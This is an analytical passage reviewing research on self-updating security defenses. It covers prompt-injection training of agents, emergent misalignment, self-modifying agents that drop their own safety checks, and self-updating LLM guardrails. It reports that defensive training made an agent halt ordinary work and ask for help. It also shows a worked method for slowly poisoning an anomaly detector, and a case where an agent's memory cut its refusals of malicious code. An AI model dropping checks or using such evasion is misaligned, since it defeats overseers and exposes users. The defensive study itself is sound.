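Training a model to resist attacks puts the defense and the values in the same weights, so a security update may change how the agent behaves when nobody is attacking it.

Dhouib and colleagues describe an agent that had to change a password. The original model fetched the verification code with its tools and finished the job. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish without help. Training had repeatedly discouraged it from following instructions found in tool outputs, and had given it much less practice at following legitimate ones. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where outside content may contain legitimate instructions, the share of tasks the Gemma model completed with no attack present fell from 61.7% to 45.6% after training with a method called SecAlign++. On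 another benchmark of office tasks, the same training raised the score from 55.9% to 66.0%. The training was meant to stop attacks, but it changed how well the model did ordinary work on both benchmarks.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found larger effects in small models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Models trained with two earlier methods failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, before reading any outside text, compared with about 3% for models without that training. One trained model completed 1% of its tasks, down from 50.5%. But a newer method, Meta SecAlign, caused almost no loss.

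Training a model on security material can also affect its unrelated behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on answers containing insecure code. The models began to give toxic and harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. A company that trains a model on examples of attacks therefore has to consider how it presents those examples. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), later work produced the same effect with medical, financial and extreme-sports data.

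Even harmless, general-purpose training data can partly remove a model's safety training, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). A security company might want a model that answers its analysts' questions about hacking. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two small models trained to stop refusing requests on one topic, either cybersecurity or safety. This training could also make them less likely to refuse requests in unrelated areas such as bias, although a small amount of training data from those areas largely restored the refusals.

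These side effects are partly avoidable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the intended task before they become broadly misaligned. Models trained on insecure code had learned the task by step 8 and were still aligned, but had become misaligned by step 40. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) recommends mixing general safety data into the training data.

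Dhouib and colleagues developed a method, RAISED, that aims to leave everything but the response to attacks unchanged. It uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher completes a task with no attack present, and the method records the probability that it gives to each possible next word or word fragment. The model in training then sees the same task, sometimes with an attack inserted, and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. It minimizes the sum, over each position i in the teacher's responses, of

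KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the teacher's distribution, pᵢ is the trained model's, and KL is a measure of the difference between them that is zero when they are identical.

In a controlled comparison on 500 harmless questions, this objective shifted the model's output distribution 44 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. In the main tests, it cut the success rate of attacks on the Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered the model's success rate on ordinary tasks by only one point. Dhouib and colleagues tested only attacks that did not adapt to the defense, so adaptive attacks may succeed more often. The trained model also inherits the errors of the original model, which serves as its teacher.

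This evidence is a good reason to freeze the model and place its defenses outside it, and it illustrates why the EU's rule on separate security updates is hard to apply to weights. But several of the experiments used small models or deliberately harmful data, so they provide little evidence about how often a careful developer's security update would have such effects.

### Limits outside the loop

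Lin and colleagues argue that critical limits must lie outside any process that optimizes the agent. Suppose an agent can rewrite its own program and keeps the versions that complete the most tasks. A safety check slows it down and rejects some work that would have scored well, so the agent tends to keep versions without the check, even if neither it nor an attacker decides to remove it. They call this "optimizer-optimizee collapse" because the system being improved is also doing the improving. They compare the protection they want with hardware that stops ordinary programs from overwriting the operating system's memory.

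HARD is less exposed to this pressure because its loop rewards security, but it still depends on the loop being unable to edit the judge model or the score that counts as a successful attack. If the rewriting model could change them, it could eliminate every recorded failure by lowering the standard.

The loop also keeps old gate rules automatically but regenerates the whole set of policy additions each time, with instructions to merge and generalize them. A rule the loop added about confirming changed bank accounts could therefore become a vaguer rule about "unusual payment details" and later disappear. A company that wants to keep such a rule should put it on the payment server.

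Fixed limits can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Ruan and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance every way an agent might fail. Suppose the payment server allows payments only to accounts on a list from January, and in June a criminal takes over one of those accounts. If nobody can change the list, the criminal can keep receiving payments. A monitor can also contain a programming error, which nobody could fix if the monitor were unchangeable.

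The objection is strong against limits that nobody can ever change, but Lin and colleagues' argument requires only limits that the agent and its defensive loop cannot change. People can still change them by a separate route, as the engineers in *S3A* do when they update the controller in person. An effect ceiling, the outer limit on what an agent may do under a grant, can work the same way.

For the payment server, the company could require signatures from three of its five key holders to change the $5,000 limit or add a payee. Removing a payee could require only one signature, because a mistaken removal would delay some payments but could not send money to a thief.

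## When have self-adjusting intrusion defenses drifted?

Requiring three of five signatures works for a payment limit, which people choose and seldom change, but it works poorly for a detector that learns what normal activity looks like, because the detector has to change whenever the company's work does. Many such detectors update themselves without anyone's approval. Researchers have measured drift in some detectors by comparing them before and after their own updates. For other systems, the update rules imply that drift could occur, but nobody has run the system long enough to observe it.

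### Learning what is normal

A detection rule describes a known attack. An anomaly detector instead builds a model of ordinary activity and raises an alarm when something departs far enough from it, so it can catch attacks that nobody has described.

Suppose the company adds a self-adjusting detector to its invoice agent. Every hour, the detector counts the supplier records the agent looks up and updates a running average. The average is 100, and a count more than 30 above it sets off an alarm. A thief copying the whole supplier list in an hour would need 400 lookups and would be caught.

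The average has to keep moving, because 120 lookups may be normal once the company has more suppliers. Researchers call such a change in the data concept drift. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it affects detectors that monitor the programs on a computer. When a user installs new software or moves to a different kind of work, the browser can start reading files it never read before, and the detector raises a false alarm. A detector that does not adjust to concept drift becomes less accurate, but one that adjusts may move away from what the company approved.

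The detector can also follow only gradual changes in normal activity, because it leaves out any hour that set off an alarm to avoid learning from attacks. It therefore accepts or rejects changes by their speed, which is a poor guide to whether they are legitimate. If the company buys a competitor and lookups jump from 100 to 150 an hour, every hour sets off an alarm and the average stays at 100, so the alarms continue until somebody intervenes. If an attacker raises the count slowly, no hour sets off an alarm and the detector learns from all of them.

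### Ninety hours without an alarm

After each hour without an alarm, the detector updates its average:

new average = (1 − a)·m + a·x

Here m is the old average, x is the latest count, and a is the weight of the latest hour, say 0.1. The agent looks up a record whenever an email mentions a supplier, so anyone who sends mail can raise the count. The attacker sends just enough to bring each hour's count to the highest value that sets off no alarm, which is m + r, where r is the margin of 30. The average then rises by a·r, or 3 lookups, every hour. After k hours it is

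m₀ + k·a·r

where m₀ is the starting average.

| Hour | Count | New average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 103 |
| 2 | 133 | 106 |
| 10 | 157 | 130 |
| 90 | 397 | 370 |

In hour 91, the thief can make 400 lookups and copy the list without an alarm. If the detector instead allowed counts up to 30% above the average, the average would grow by 3% an hour and the thief would need only 39 hours of preparation. A thief who doesn't know the margin can take smaller steps and wait longer.

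*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyzes this attack on detectors that measure many features at once. Such a detector represents normal activity as a ball around a central point and raises an alarm for anything outside it. If the center is an average of n examples, an attacker who places each new example on the edge of the ball can move the center by r/n each time, where r is the ball's radius. The total movement grows in proportion to the number of examples the attacker adds, as it does for the invoice agent.

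### Making the attack slower

One answer is to forget nothing. Nelson and Joseph (2006), in *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model*, showed that the attacker's effort then grows exponentially with the distance. If the invoice detector averages its whole history, which starts with N hours, the average after k hours of attack is about

m₀ + r·ln(1 + k/N)

With 1,000 hours of history, raising the average from 100 to 370 would take about 8.1 million hours, or more than 900 years. But the average also responds slowly to legitimate changes in use. If normal use rose to 125 lookups, the average would be only 112.5 after another 1,000 hours.

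Kloft and Laskov also calculate what happens when the attacker supplies only some of the data. Suppose the attacker controls a share v of the hours, scattered at random, and honest hours stay at 100. Each honest hour pulls the average back, and the pull gets stronger as the average rises. On average, the shift stops growing at

r·v/(1 − v)

An attacker who controls half the hours can raise the average by 30, but would need to control nine hours out of ten to raise it by 270. This limit no longer holds if the attacker's hours are consecutive, for example over a four-day holiday when nobody else is using the agent.

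A median withstands such a burst better than an average. If the attacker supplies fewer than half of the counts, the median stays within the range of the genuine counts. With a median of the last 30 days, the attacker would need at least 360 hours instead of 90. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) took a similar approach with a detector for large networks. Attackers could add junk traffic, a little more each week, until the detector accepted a later attack. The researchers replaced the detector's statistical method with one that gives less weight to extreme values, and the junk traffic then had little effect.

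The company could also set a ceiling that the detector cannot change. If the average could not exceed 150 without a person's approval, the attacker would reach that ceiling after 17 hours and get no further. Someone would have to review the ceiling as the company grew, but would not have to approve every hourly update.

### Training on the detector's own labels

Labeling traffic as harmless or malicious is slow work for people, so some detectors label it themselves. *AOC-IDS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes one for networks of connected devices. The detector first trains on the 20% of its training records that have correct labels. A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for normal records similar to one another and unlike those for attacks. The detector scores every record by its similarity to the average normal one and fits two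 bell curves to the scores, one for normal traffic and one for attacks. A new record gets the label of the curve under which its score is more probable. After every 2,000 or so new records (2,784 in one of the two datasets), the detector retrains on all the data so far, including the labels it has produced.

A wrong label can therefore lead to more wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that the detector could end up worse than if it had never been updated, and they include two protections. First, the detector always computes the average normal record from the initial, correctly labeled data. This average is only partly fixed, because the initial records pass through the latest version of the neural network. Second, the detector randomly flips 5% or 20% of its own labels, depending on the dataset, so that its mistakes don't all push it in the same direction.

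Zhang and colleagues tested the detector before and after about 50 updates on two standard collections of network traffic.

| | NSL-KDD, before | NSL-KDD, after | UNSW-NB15, before | UNSW-NB15, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 87.1% | 96.2% | 82.5% | 89.7% |
| Alarms that were false | 11.9% | 14.0% | 3.4% | 9.4% |

The detector caught more attacks, but the share of its alarms that were false nearly tripled on UNSW-NB15. This is measured drift, and concept drift is unlikely to explain it because Zhang and colleagues describe that dataset's traffic as static. When they instead trained the detector on correct labels for all the data, only 0.6% of its alarms were false, though it caught fewer attacks (85.8%). The self-generated labels therefore seem a more likely cause than the additional data.

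Whether the updated detector is worse depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A company that blocks traffic automatically might prefer the original. An approver who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a small improvement, from 88.7% to 89.2%. The experiments also didn't test how the detector would respond to someone who tried to poison it by deliberately sending traffic that it would mislabel.

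### Which surprises to remember

METANOIA, Ying and colleagues' system, is designed to learn only from unexpected events that are harmless. It records how the programs on a computer interact with files and network connections, and analyzes these interactions in 15-minute windows. It uses the history of each program and file to predict the type of the next event. It treats an event as anomalous when the prediction error is more than two standard deviations above the window's average.

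METANOIA then uses a suspicion score to select what to store in memory. Every network connection starts at 1, and every program and file starts at 0. The score spreads when, for example, a program receives data from a connection and writes it to a file, and each transfer multiplies the score by 0.95. If an anomalous program scores below 0.5, it enters a memory of anomalies treated as harmless, which METANOIA uses later so that new learning doesn't erase earlier learning. Programs with higher scores go through another filter instead, which can raise an alarm.

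Ying and colleagues tested METANOIA on six recordings from exercises run by DARPA, a US military research agency, in which testers attacked working computers. Continuous learning alone raised false alarms in an average of 340 of about 690 windows, and fewer than 2% of its alarms were correct. The full system averaged 6.7 false alarms, 43% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 95% of the windows that contained attacks.

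The same paper shows that a fixed reference can also be fragile. KAIROS, an earlier detector, measures how rare a file or program is against a few chosen days of normal activity. When Ying and colleagues changed which days it used, its false alarms on one recording rose from 1 to 95.

The METANOIA paper also reports whether the system's memory had taken in any of the attacks, which few such studies do. In five recordings it had not. In the sixth, from an Android device, 12 of the 1,504 remembered items belonged to the attack. The device's logs did not record programs starting other programs, so METANOIA could not carry suspicion from one program to the next. It also missed one of the three attack windows in that recording, but the contamination may not have caused the miss, because the gap in the logs could explain both problems.

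METANOIA may have another weakness, which nobody has measured. As published, the rule multiplies a program's suspicion score by 0.95 even when the program reads a harmless file. A program that received data from the internet would start at 0.95, and 13 such reads would bring it down to 0.49, low enough to enter the memory. An attacker who knew this might program malware to read harmless files before doing anything unusual. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the memory makes METANOIA more sensitive to poisoning. They report good results from a test with attack data in the training set, but they give no figures.

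### Learning from whether a response worked

A system can adjust how it responds to attacks as well as how it detects them. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) describes a response system for cars, where, as in the AICA design, help from specialists may come too late. The system chooses from a fixed list of 33 responses, such as restarting a component, isolating it or putting the car in safe mode. Each response has scores of 0, 1, 10 or 100 for its benefits to safety, finances, operation and privacy. In the version that Hamad and colleagues prefer, the system picks the response with the greatest total benefit whose cost is below the impact of the attack.

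After the response, the intrusion detector reports whether the attack has stopped. If it hasn't, REACT lowers all of the response's benefit scores by one level, from 100 to 10, from 10 to 1, or from 1 to 0. If the response worked, REACT restores any scores it had lowered and randomly changes the weights on them by up to 20%, to make its choices harder to predict.

Three failures in a row can therefore reduce a response's best score from 100 to 0. The score recovers only after the response succeeds, but REACT is unlikely to choose a response with no benefit left. If an attacker can make safe mode appear to fail three times, perhaps by setting off the detector again after each attempt, REACT might stop using safe mode even when it would work. Hamad and colleagues assumed the detector's reports are trustworthy, so they did not examine this attack.

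The random changes could also accumulate. The paper doesn't specify whether each change is applied to the original weight or the latest one. If it's applied to the latest, and all values between −20% and +20% are equally likely, the median weight would fall by about half over 100 successes, because a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves a weight at 96% of its starting value.

Both problems are inferences from the design. Hamad and colleagues tested the adjustments over five rounds, with outcomes set in advance to either all successes or all failures. After repeated failures, the preferred version moved to responses with lower benefits and higher costs, as intended. A longer test with mixed outcomes could show whether the scores return to sensible values. REACT cannot choose a response that isn't on its list, however the scores change, so an approver can at least review everything it might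 do.

### The best of several wrong models

A defense can also learn about its situation, such as how often attacks succeed or how many alerts ordinary customers cause. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Conjectural Online Learning. The defender starts with a list of candidate models and a probability for each. When new alerts arrive, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of the models that predicted them well. It then picks a model at random, weighted by those probabilities, simulates a few steps ahead and decides whether to act, for instance by restoring servers that an intruder may control.

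The list of models may not include the true one, as in Hammar and colleagues' example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Researchers first mistook it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organizations responded as they would to ransomware. But NotPetya was designed to destroy, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

To measure how badly a candidate model c fits, they use

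K(c) = average of ln[ P(alerts | true model) / P(alerts | c) ]

K is zero for a model that predicts the alerts exactly as well as the true model. The paper proves that the defender's probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidate models with the lowest K, even if every candidate is wrong.

The best candidate may still be a poor one. In one experiment, attacks always succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates from 0% to 80%. If the defender could observe each outcome directly, K would be ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, for the 80% model and about 0.69 for a 50% model. The defender would settle on 80% and keep underestimating the attacker however much evidence it collected. In related experiments, Hammar and colleagues found that the defender's losses grew as its beliefs moved further from the truth.

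For network features such as these, the proof also requires the true values to stay fixed. When the number of customers changed at every step, the defender's probabilities did not settle. This measured limit matters because constant change is the usual reason for wanting a defense that learns.

Hammar and colleagues also ran the method on a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers and compared it with Snort, a widely used rule-based program. Midway through, they changed the pattern of alerts, and the method adapted. It was among the best at both blocking attackers and sparing customers, while each of the two Snort settings did well on only one of these. But the method chose from a list of just two patterns, the ones used before and after the change. The experiment shows that the method can recognize a change its designers expected. If the change had been unexpected, the method would have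 picked whichever of the two patterns fit better, even if neither fit well.

In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) apply a similar idea to a small language model with 14 billion weights. The model reads logs, guesses the attacker's tactics, simulates several possible responses, and predicts the next alerts. When the real alerts differ, GPT-5.2, a larger model, picks a new explanation from a supplied list of tactics. On recorded incidents, the system recovered up to 23% faster than three general-purpose models from 2025. However, GPT-5.2 helped to grade the system as well as guide it, because it also judged which actions were superfluous, and each of those counted as extra recovery time.

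Gao and colleagues tested three components by removing them, and found that the revision of tactics helped least. They suggest the incidents were too short for it to matter, since most needed about five actions. The model also predicts alerts worst during normal activity, with an accuracy score of 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the most common combinations of attack tactics. A wrong prediction may reflect ordinary background noise rather than a new tactic. Gao and colleagues did not measure drift. The revised guess becomes part of the text for that incident and does not change the model's weights, so revisions would not accumulate from one incident to the next unless somebody stored them.

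### False alarms in a working network

Researchers have tested few of these responders under realistic conditions. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) noted that existing provably optimal response systems had been checked only by mathematical analysis or in simulation. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found a handful of tests on more realistic networks, all with fewer than ten machines.

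The experiment ran on a 37-machine cyber range, a virtual network built for security exercises. Simulated employees sent emails and opened files while an automated attacker spent two hours trying to take over machines. In its guided setting, the attacker followed the fastest route to the payroll machine. In its exploratory setting, it chose targets more randomly. The defender could shut a machine down or cut its connections to other parts of the network. The defender's penalty rose with each machine the attacker controlled and each machine the defender had disabled.

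Nyberg and colleagues trained two agents in a simulator. One trained with perfect alerts, and the other with 1% false alarms and 1% missed attacks. They compared both with a simple heuristic that responded to every alert, with a policy of doing nothing, and with five people who had experience in reading logs. The 134 automated runs and the human trials gave these average costs when the simulated employees were active:

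| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple heuristic | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with errors | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The agent trained with errors did better than the heuristic, which did better than the agent trained with perfect alerts. While employees were active on the real network, each type of attack step had a 3.3% chance of being falsely reported at any moment, even with no attacker present. The agent trained with perfect alerts had no experience of false alerts and kept disabling healthy machines. Against the guided attacker, no automated defender did better than doing nothing, because that attacker took over few valuable machines and the defenses caused greater losses than they prevented. People kept losses low against both attackers,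 mainly by ignoring false alarms, although five people are too few for a precise comparison.

None of these agents learned during the test, so their mistakes are not drift. But a self-adjusting responder in the same network would have to learn from the same alerts. If it treated each false alarm as a real attack, and the quiet after it shut down a machine as proof that the shutdown had worked, it would reinforce an unnecessary response. REACT does not consider this possibility because it assumes the detector is trustworthy.

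### Tests that lasted days or less

The tests of the systems that adapt were short, and most replayed old recordings or ran in simulation.

| System | What it learns from | What it cannot change | Extent of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC-IDS | Its own labels | The initial labeled records | About 50 updates |
| METANOIA | Surprises with low suspicion scores | The rule that network connections are suspicious | Six recordings of 6 to 10 days |
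| REACT | The detector's report on each response | The list of responses | Five rounds |
| Conjectural Online Learning | Alerts | The list of candidate models | Up to about three hours for beliefs to settle |
| Gao and colleagues' responder | Differences between predicted and real alerts | The list of possible tactics | About five actions per incident |

The clearest failures occurred where a system learned from unchecked data. AOC-IDS raised more false alarms after training on its own labels. The running average failed because the attacker could supply its data and no fixed reference limited how far it could move. METANOIA's memory took in parts of an attack when the logs no longer supported the suspicion score meant to keep attacks out. A guardrail that learns from text users send to a language model can face the same conditions.

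A fixed reference helps, but nobody has tested any of these systems for months against an attacker who was trying to make it drift. The attack on the invoice agent's detector takes 90 hours, so it would fit into METANOIA's longest recording, which covers 247 hours. If the attacker took steps a tenth as large, the attack would take 900 hours, more than five weeks, and none of these tests lasted long enough to reveal it.

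## Do self-updating guardrails for language models stay within their limits?

The security company Sangfor has run a self-updating guardrail on its customers' live traffic since April 2026. The guardrail is a small language model that labels exchanges between users and a larger model as harmful or harmless. When it misses a new kind of attack, a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails) writes training data about the attack, retrains the guardrail and deploys the new version. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that decides which versions SESG releases and the test scores of six successive versions. With both, we can work out how far the rule would have let the guardrail drift and check how far it did.

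### From a missed attack to a new version

Sometimes the guardrail misses a new jailbreak, a way of disguising a harmful request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese or as a system of equations. It can also miss an undisguised request, such as a question about betting strategy, because nobody trained it on the subject.

Sangfor's blue team, its defensive security staff, learns of new jailbreaks from customers, internal exercises, research papers and forums. The team also uses software to find unfamiliar subjects. The software converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the conversation's average distance from the ten most similar ones in the training data. It picks out conversations that are more unusual than 99% of the training data, sorts them into groups, and sends a group to the blue team once it contains 30 conversations. The team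 decides whether the group is a new threat, a harmless change in what users discuss, or noise.

If it is a threat, the team spends about two hours confirming it and preparing a description, which draws the line between harmful and innocent cases, and at least 30 examples. Three agents then do the rest:

- The generation agent spends about five hours writing some 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a jailbreak, it infers the rewriting rules from the blue team's examples and applies them to plain requests from a labeled pool of more than 100,000. For a new subject, it imitates the examples and also writes innocent requests on the same subject, so that the guardrail cannot succeed by blocking the subject altogether.
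- The validation agent takes about three hours. It checks the examples and their labels, and then runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each one. It keeps every example that the guardrail got wrong even once or was unsure about, and a smaller number of easy ones.
- The routing agent takes about six hours to train a new guardrail on everything SESG has kept from this and earlier rounds, test it, and decide what happens next.

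The whole round takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the routing agent adds a second stage of training. Sangfor's staff needed 40 to 90 hours to do the same work by hand. In the earlier example of the invoice agents, where each hour of delay cost $1,000, the shorter round would save at least $16,000 per threat.

From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, and the blue team took over after two failed rounds. Before SESG, the team could handle at most three or four new threats a month.

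### Guardrails that err in one direction

Ming and colleagues found that a guardrail facing an unfamiliar threat usually errs much more in one direction, either missing harmful requests or blocking harmless ones. The original version caught only 42.58% of harmful gambling requests. With role-play, it caught 97.38% of harmful requests, such as one asking the model to play a drug and advertise itself to new users, but it also blocked 66.87% of harmless ones. One harmless request in the test asked the model to play a Roman fire chief evacuating a bathhouse.

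The validation agent corrects for this when it chooses the training data. The examples the guardrail gets wrong are mostly from one label, so training on those alone would push it too far the other way. The agent therefore adds back some easy examples, with more of them from the label the guardrail already handles well. After retraining, the guardrail caught 98.88% of harmful gambling requests and blocked 1.50% of harmless ones. For role-play, the figures were 97.70% and 1.71%. With the proportions reversed, the guardrail blocked 8.02% of harmless gambling requests, but the results for role-play changed little. Training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well as training on the selected ones, so the main benefit of selection is a smaller training set.

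SESG's release rule does not consider the two kinds of error separately. It uses F1, a single score that combines them:

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The score is calculated from the number of harmful requests blocked, harmful requests missed, and harmless requests blocked. The original guardrail scored 84 on the role-play test while blocking two-thirds of harmless requests. The test has 1,260 harmful requests and 643 harmless ones, so a guardrail that blocked every request would score nearly 80.

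A version needs a score of 95 to be released. On the role-play test, it could reach that score by catching every attack but blocking 132 of the 643 harmless requests, or by blocking no harmless requests but missing 120 attacks. The release rule does not distinguish between these versions, although the first would annoy customers and the second would let in about one attack in ten. Separate limits on missed attacks and false alarms would do so, and SESG already has the data to apply them.

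### Who approves a release?

The routing agent sends a version back to the generation agent if it scores below 90 on the new threat. It releases a version that scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Any other version gets a second stage of training, which rewards correct labels and penalizes missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. That version is then tested again, and people take over after repeated failures.

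Ming and colleagues state that people act at only two points, when they confirm a threat and when they take over one that SESG cannot close. They describe a release step in which a version that passes the automatic tests goes into service without anyone's approval. But they also write that the pace of updates depends on how quickly new threats surface and "clear release review". They don't describe this review or count any staff time for it, and the phrase may refer to the automatic tests. In the published design, then, a person authorizes the start of each update but not its release. A customer would be wise to ask Sangfor what the review involves.

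The researchers kept the person at the start, even though this slows the system down, because the check keeps the evidence clean and makes SESG "hard to poison". The generation and validation agents both rely on the blue team's description. If an attacker could get a false description accepted, the generation agent would write mislabeled examples and the validation agent would approve them. Without this human check, an attacker might need to send only 30 similar messages on an unusual subject.

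SESG is also protected against poisoned jailbreak examples because it takes only rewriting rules from them. The requests and their labels come from Sangfor's own pool. This is safer than the running average in the invoice agent's detector, which an attacker could raise directly by sending mail. But when the subject is new, the generation agent imitates the examples, so skewed examples could do more harm. Ming and colleagues do not report testing SESG against poisoning.

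People are also better than current software at noticing some threats. AdaptiveGuard, a system tested against SESG, starts learning when its detector flags an input as unusual. The detector never flagged two of the six threats because the requests looked ordinary. On one of them, AdaptiveGuard scored 18.80 and SESG scored 99.12.

That threat consisted of false claims about which country a territory belongs to. Sangfor sorts harmful content into ten categories that follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where it operates, including terrorism, the promotion of self-harm and "damaging national reputation". In one published example, the user wrongly assumes that Chongqing is a South Korean municipality. But where two governments claim the same territory, the blue team's description would determine which claim the guardrail lets through. The team therefore makes a decision about values when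 it confirms a threat of this kind, although customers receive the result as a security update.

### What six releases could lose

The release rule compares each version only with the one it replaces, so permitted losses can add up, as in the earlier example of a filter that lost 0.2 percentage points with each update. A guardrail's score on classical Chinese jailbreaks could drop 5 points per round, from 97 to 67 in six rounds, and every version would still pass. If the guardrail raised no false alarms, a score of 67 would mean that it missed half of the attacks. The rule would also allow its scores on all other earlier threats to drop 5 points in each of those rounds. At Sangfor's pace of 14 threats in two months, six rounds would take less than four weeks.

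If the rule instead compared each version with the score the guardrail had when it first learned to handle the threat, the limit would stay at 92 no matter how many rounds followed. Sangfor could make this change with almost no extra work, because the routing agent already runs the tests.

In practice, the scores barely moved. The table gives F1 scores for the six threats, in the order in which SESG dealt with them.

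| Threat | Original guardrail | When SESG first released a fix | Lowest score in later versions | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 95.23 | 96.24 |
| False territorial claims | 21.56 | 98.98 | 98.85 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 97.87 |
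| Mathematical disguise | 57.95 | 97.00 | – | 97.00 |

The largest drop in any score from one version to the next was 0.83 points, on gambling. The largest drop from a score's level at first release was 1.42 points, on classical Chinese, and most of that loss had disappeared by the sixth version.

The training method probably explains this stability. SESG trains each version from the same base model on the data kept from every round, so no version starts from its predecessor's weights. The predecessor still has a small influence, because the deployed guardrail affects which new examples SESG keeps. The 5-point limit seems not to have contributed. Two versions needed the second stage of training, both because they scored below 95 on the new threat, and neither had lost more than about 2 points on an earlier one. The results are good evidence for retraining from the base model on all the data,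 but they don't show whether the limit would work if the guardrail began to deteriorate.

The six threats are also a selection from the 15, and some of the tests are small. The test on dangerous safety advice has 184 requests, so one more mistake lowers the score by about 0.4 points.

The rule also doesn't protect abilities that it doesn't test. In the fifth round, the second stage of training raised the score on all five known threats but lowered it from 73.19 to 68.67 on mathematical disguises, which SESG had not yet dealt with. Ming and colleagues tracked six public benchmarks of general screening, which are not part of the rule. The score on one fell from 77.75 to 73.76 between the third and fourth versions, then recovered to 76.76. The other five ended slightly higher than they began.

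The final version did less well on attacks that the researchers reproduced from other groups' publications. These tests contain no harmless requests, so only missed attacks can lower the score. On one set of mathematically disguised attacks, the final version scored 92.36, which means it caught about 86% of them. This is still a large improvement over the original version, which scored 71.47 and caught about 56%.

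### Guardrail programs with security holes

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a self-updating defense that can also write new programs. Like HARD, which rewrites an agent's rules after failed runs, it leaves the agent's model unchanged. A language model examines the user's request and the agent's planned actions. If it finds a risk that calls for a tool, it writes a short Python program to detect that risk. EVOLVE looks for a similar program in its library, merges the two, and tests the result in an isolated environment. In one test of 252 cases, the library grew from 21 programs after the first 30 cases to 84 at the end, without a person approving any of them.

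The guardrail programs often had vulnerabilities. In tests with the language models DeepSeek and GPT-4o, an average of more than 20% of newly written programs contained at least one of ten common security weaknesses, even though the instructions listed all ten and told the model to avoid them. The figure reached 50% for programs that GPT-4o wrote to protect smart devices. In one case, a user asked an agent to analyze genetic data and send the results to a doctor, and the first version of the guardrail program wrote sensitive information to a log file, where others might read it.

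EVOLVE therefore audits each program before adding it to the library. A language model checks the program for the ten weaknesses and repairs any it finds, in up to three rounds. EVOLVE discards any program that still fails. Auditing cut the share of programs with weaknesses from 44.78% to 8.20% among those DeepSeek wrote for programming tasks, and from 15.89% to 1.87% among those GPT-4o wrote for financial tasks.

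These percentages come from the judgments of an auditor that runs on the same language model that wrote the programs, so it might miss the same weaknesses that the model failed to avoid. To test this, Yang and colleagues asked four security researchers to inspect samples without seeing the auditor's verdicts. The researchers found weaknesses in 86 of 360 programs (24%) before auditing and 26 of 360 (7%) afterwards. They agreed with the auditor on 91% to 98% of programs, depending on the sample. In the audited samples, they flagged six programs that the auditor had passed. The auditing seems to work well for these ten weaknesses, though the researchers used the same list and might not have reported anything outside it.

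A program can be free of these weaknesses and still miss a threat that the program it replaces would catch. Yang and colleagues print an early and a later version of a program that guards secret files. The early version flags the command "less secret.txt", which displays the file. The later version covers many more cases, but it first looks for words such as "read", "open" or "cat" and reports no danger if it finds none. "Less" is not on that list, so the same command would get through unless the user's request happened to contain one of the listed words. A regression test that reran the old version's cases would catch the mistake, but EVOLVE's loop does not include one.

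EVOLVE performed well overall, with F1 scores of 86 to 92 on three benchmarks. In a separate test with the library frozen, GPT-4o judged 78% of cases correctly with the programs and 63% without them. Neither result measures whether later versions still detect what earlier ones did.

### Agents that learn unsafe habits

SESG and EVOLVE update defenses, but most experiments on harmful self-modification study agents that learn from experience to do their ordinary work better. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for cases in which this learning leads to unintended harm. The agents in these experiments had no release rule like SESG's, so the results show what can happen when nothing checks an update before it takes effect.

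One experiment tested a coding agent that stores advice from its past work in memory. The agent went through a standard set of programming problems three times, and the model's weights never changed. Before it had any memory, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code and fulfilled 0.6%. Afterwards, it refused 54.4% and fulfilled 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

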